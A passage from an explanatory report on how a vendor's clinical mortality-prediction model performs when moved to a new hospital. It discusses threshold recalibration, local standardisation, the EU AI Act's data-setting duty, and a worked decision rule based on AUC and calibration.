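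Choosing a new threshold takes far fewer outcomes than fine-tuning. Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the disease, and Birmingham chose its thresholds with 93 of them, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within about 7 percentage points. Fine-tuning raised the AUC by 0.010 at Birmingham, using about 3,100 patients, and by 0.020 at Portsmouth, using about 11,400. The Bedfordshire results are weak evidence because the test set contained only 29 patients with COVID-19.

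Yang and colleagues assumed that vendors would not share the means and standard deviations they had used to standardise the training data, so each receiving trust standardised its inputs with its own. This removes differences in mean and standard deviation before the data reach the model, so an MMD on the standardised inputs could be small even where the original patients differed a lot. Standardising locally may also have caused part of the lost sensitivity. If one trust's patients are generally more ill, standardising them against each other makes a severely ill patient look average.

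### The European Union's AI Act

Article 10(4) of the AI Act will require the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use it, as far as its intended purpose requires. The duty falls on the provider, here the vendor, and the article prescribes no distance or statistical test. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, and would probably apply to a mortality model. A European hospital could already ask the vendor which hospitals supplied the test data and how they resemble its own.

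### One hospital's decision

Suppose the hospital with the vendor's offer has 500 past stays with known outcomes, including 50 that ended in death. The vendor reports an AUC of 0.84 on held-out source patients. The hospital decides in advance to use the model only if it is 95% sure that the AUC on its own patients is at least 0.75.

The hospital can start from the losses seen at other sites. Using the earlier average loss of 0.037 and standard deviation of 0.05, it should expect an AUC of about 0.80, with a 14% chance that the AUC is below 0.75. This estimate is too uncertain to justify deploying the model.

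The hospital then compares its inputs with the source's. If the MMD test rejected, that would not change the decision, because nearly any two hospitals differ. The size of the distance might help a little. If it predicted losses as well as the combined distance did for the GeoDE photographs, the 14% would fall to 6% for a hospital one standard deviation closer to the source than average, and rise to 23% for a hospital one standard deviation further away. The hospital would still need outcomes in both cases. Finding an error in the data would matter more. If the witness function pointed to creatinine and the hospital found that its laboratory used different units, it should convert the values first.

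Next it runs the model on the 500 past stays. Combining the result with the earlier expectation, and treating both as normally distributed, gives the following rule:

| AUC on 500 local stays | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0.80 or higher | Use the model, since the chance that the true AUC is below 0.75 is now 5% or less |
| 0.72 to 0.80 | Collect more outcomes |
| Below 0.72 | Decline, since the true AUC is more likely than not to be below 0.75 |

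With 2,000 stays, an AUC of 0.78 would be enough to go ahead, and the hospital would decline below 0.74.

The site should also compare the predicted number of deaths with the actual number. If the model predicts 50 deaths, chance alone would rarely give fewer than 37 or more than 63. A count of 75 would be a reason to recalibrate the model and check its alarm threshold, but not to reject it if the AUC was good.

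These 500 stays would be too few to reveal a moderate difference in the model's performance between groups of patients. If a fifth of the deaths were in a minority group, the hospital would have only ten deaths from which to estimate how often the model misses deaths in that group. It would have to keep counting missed deaths after it started using the model.
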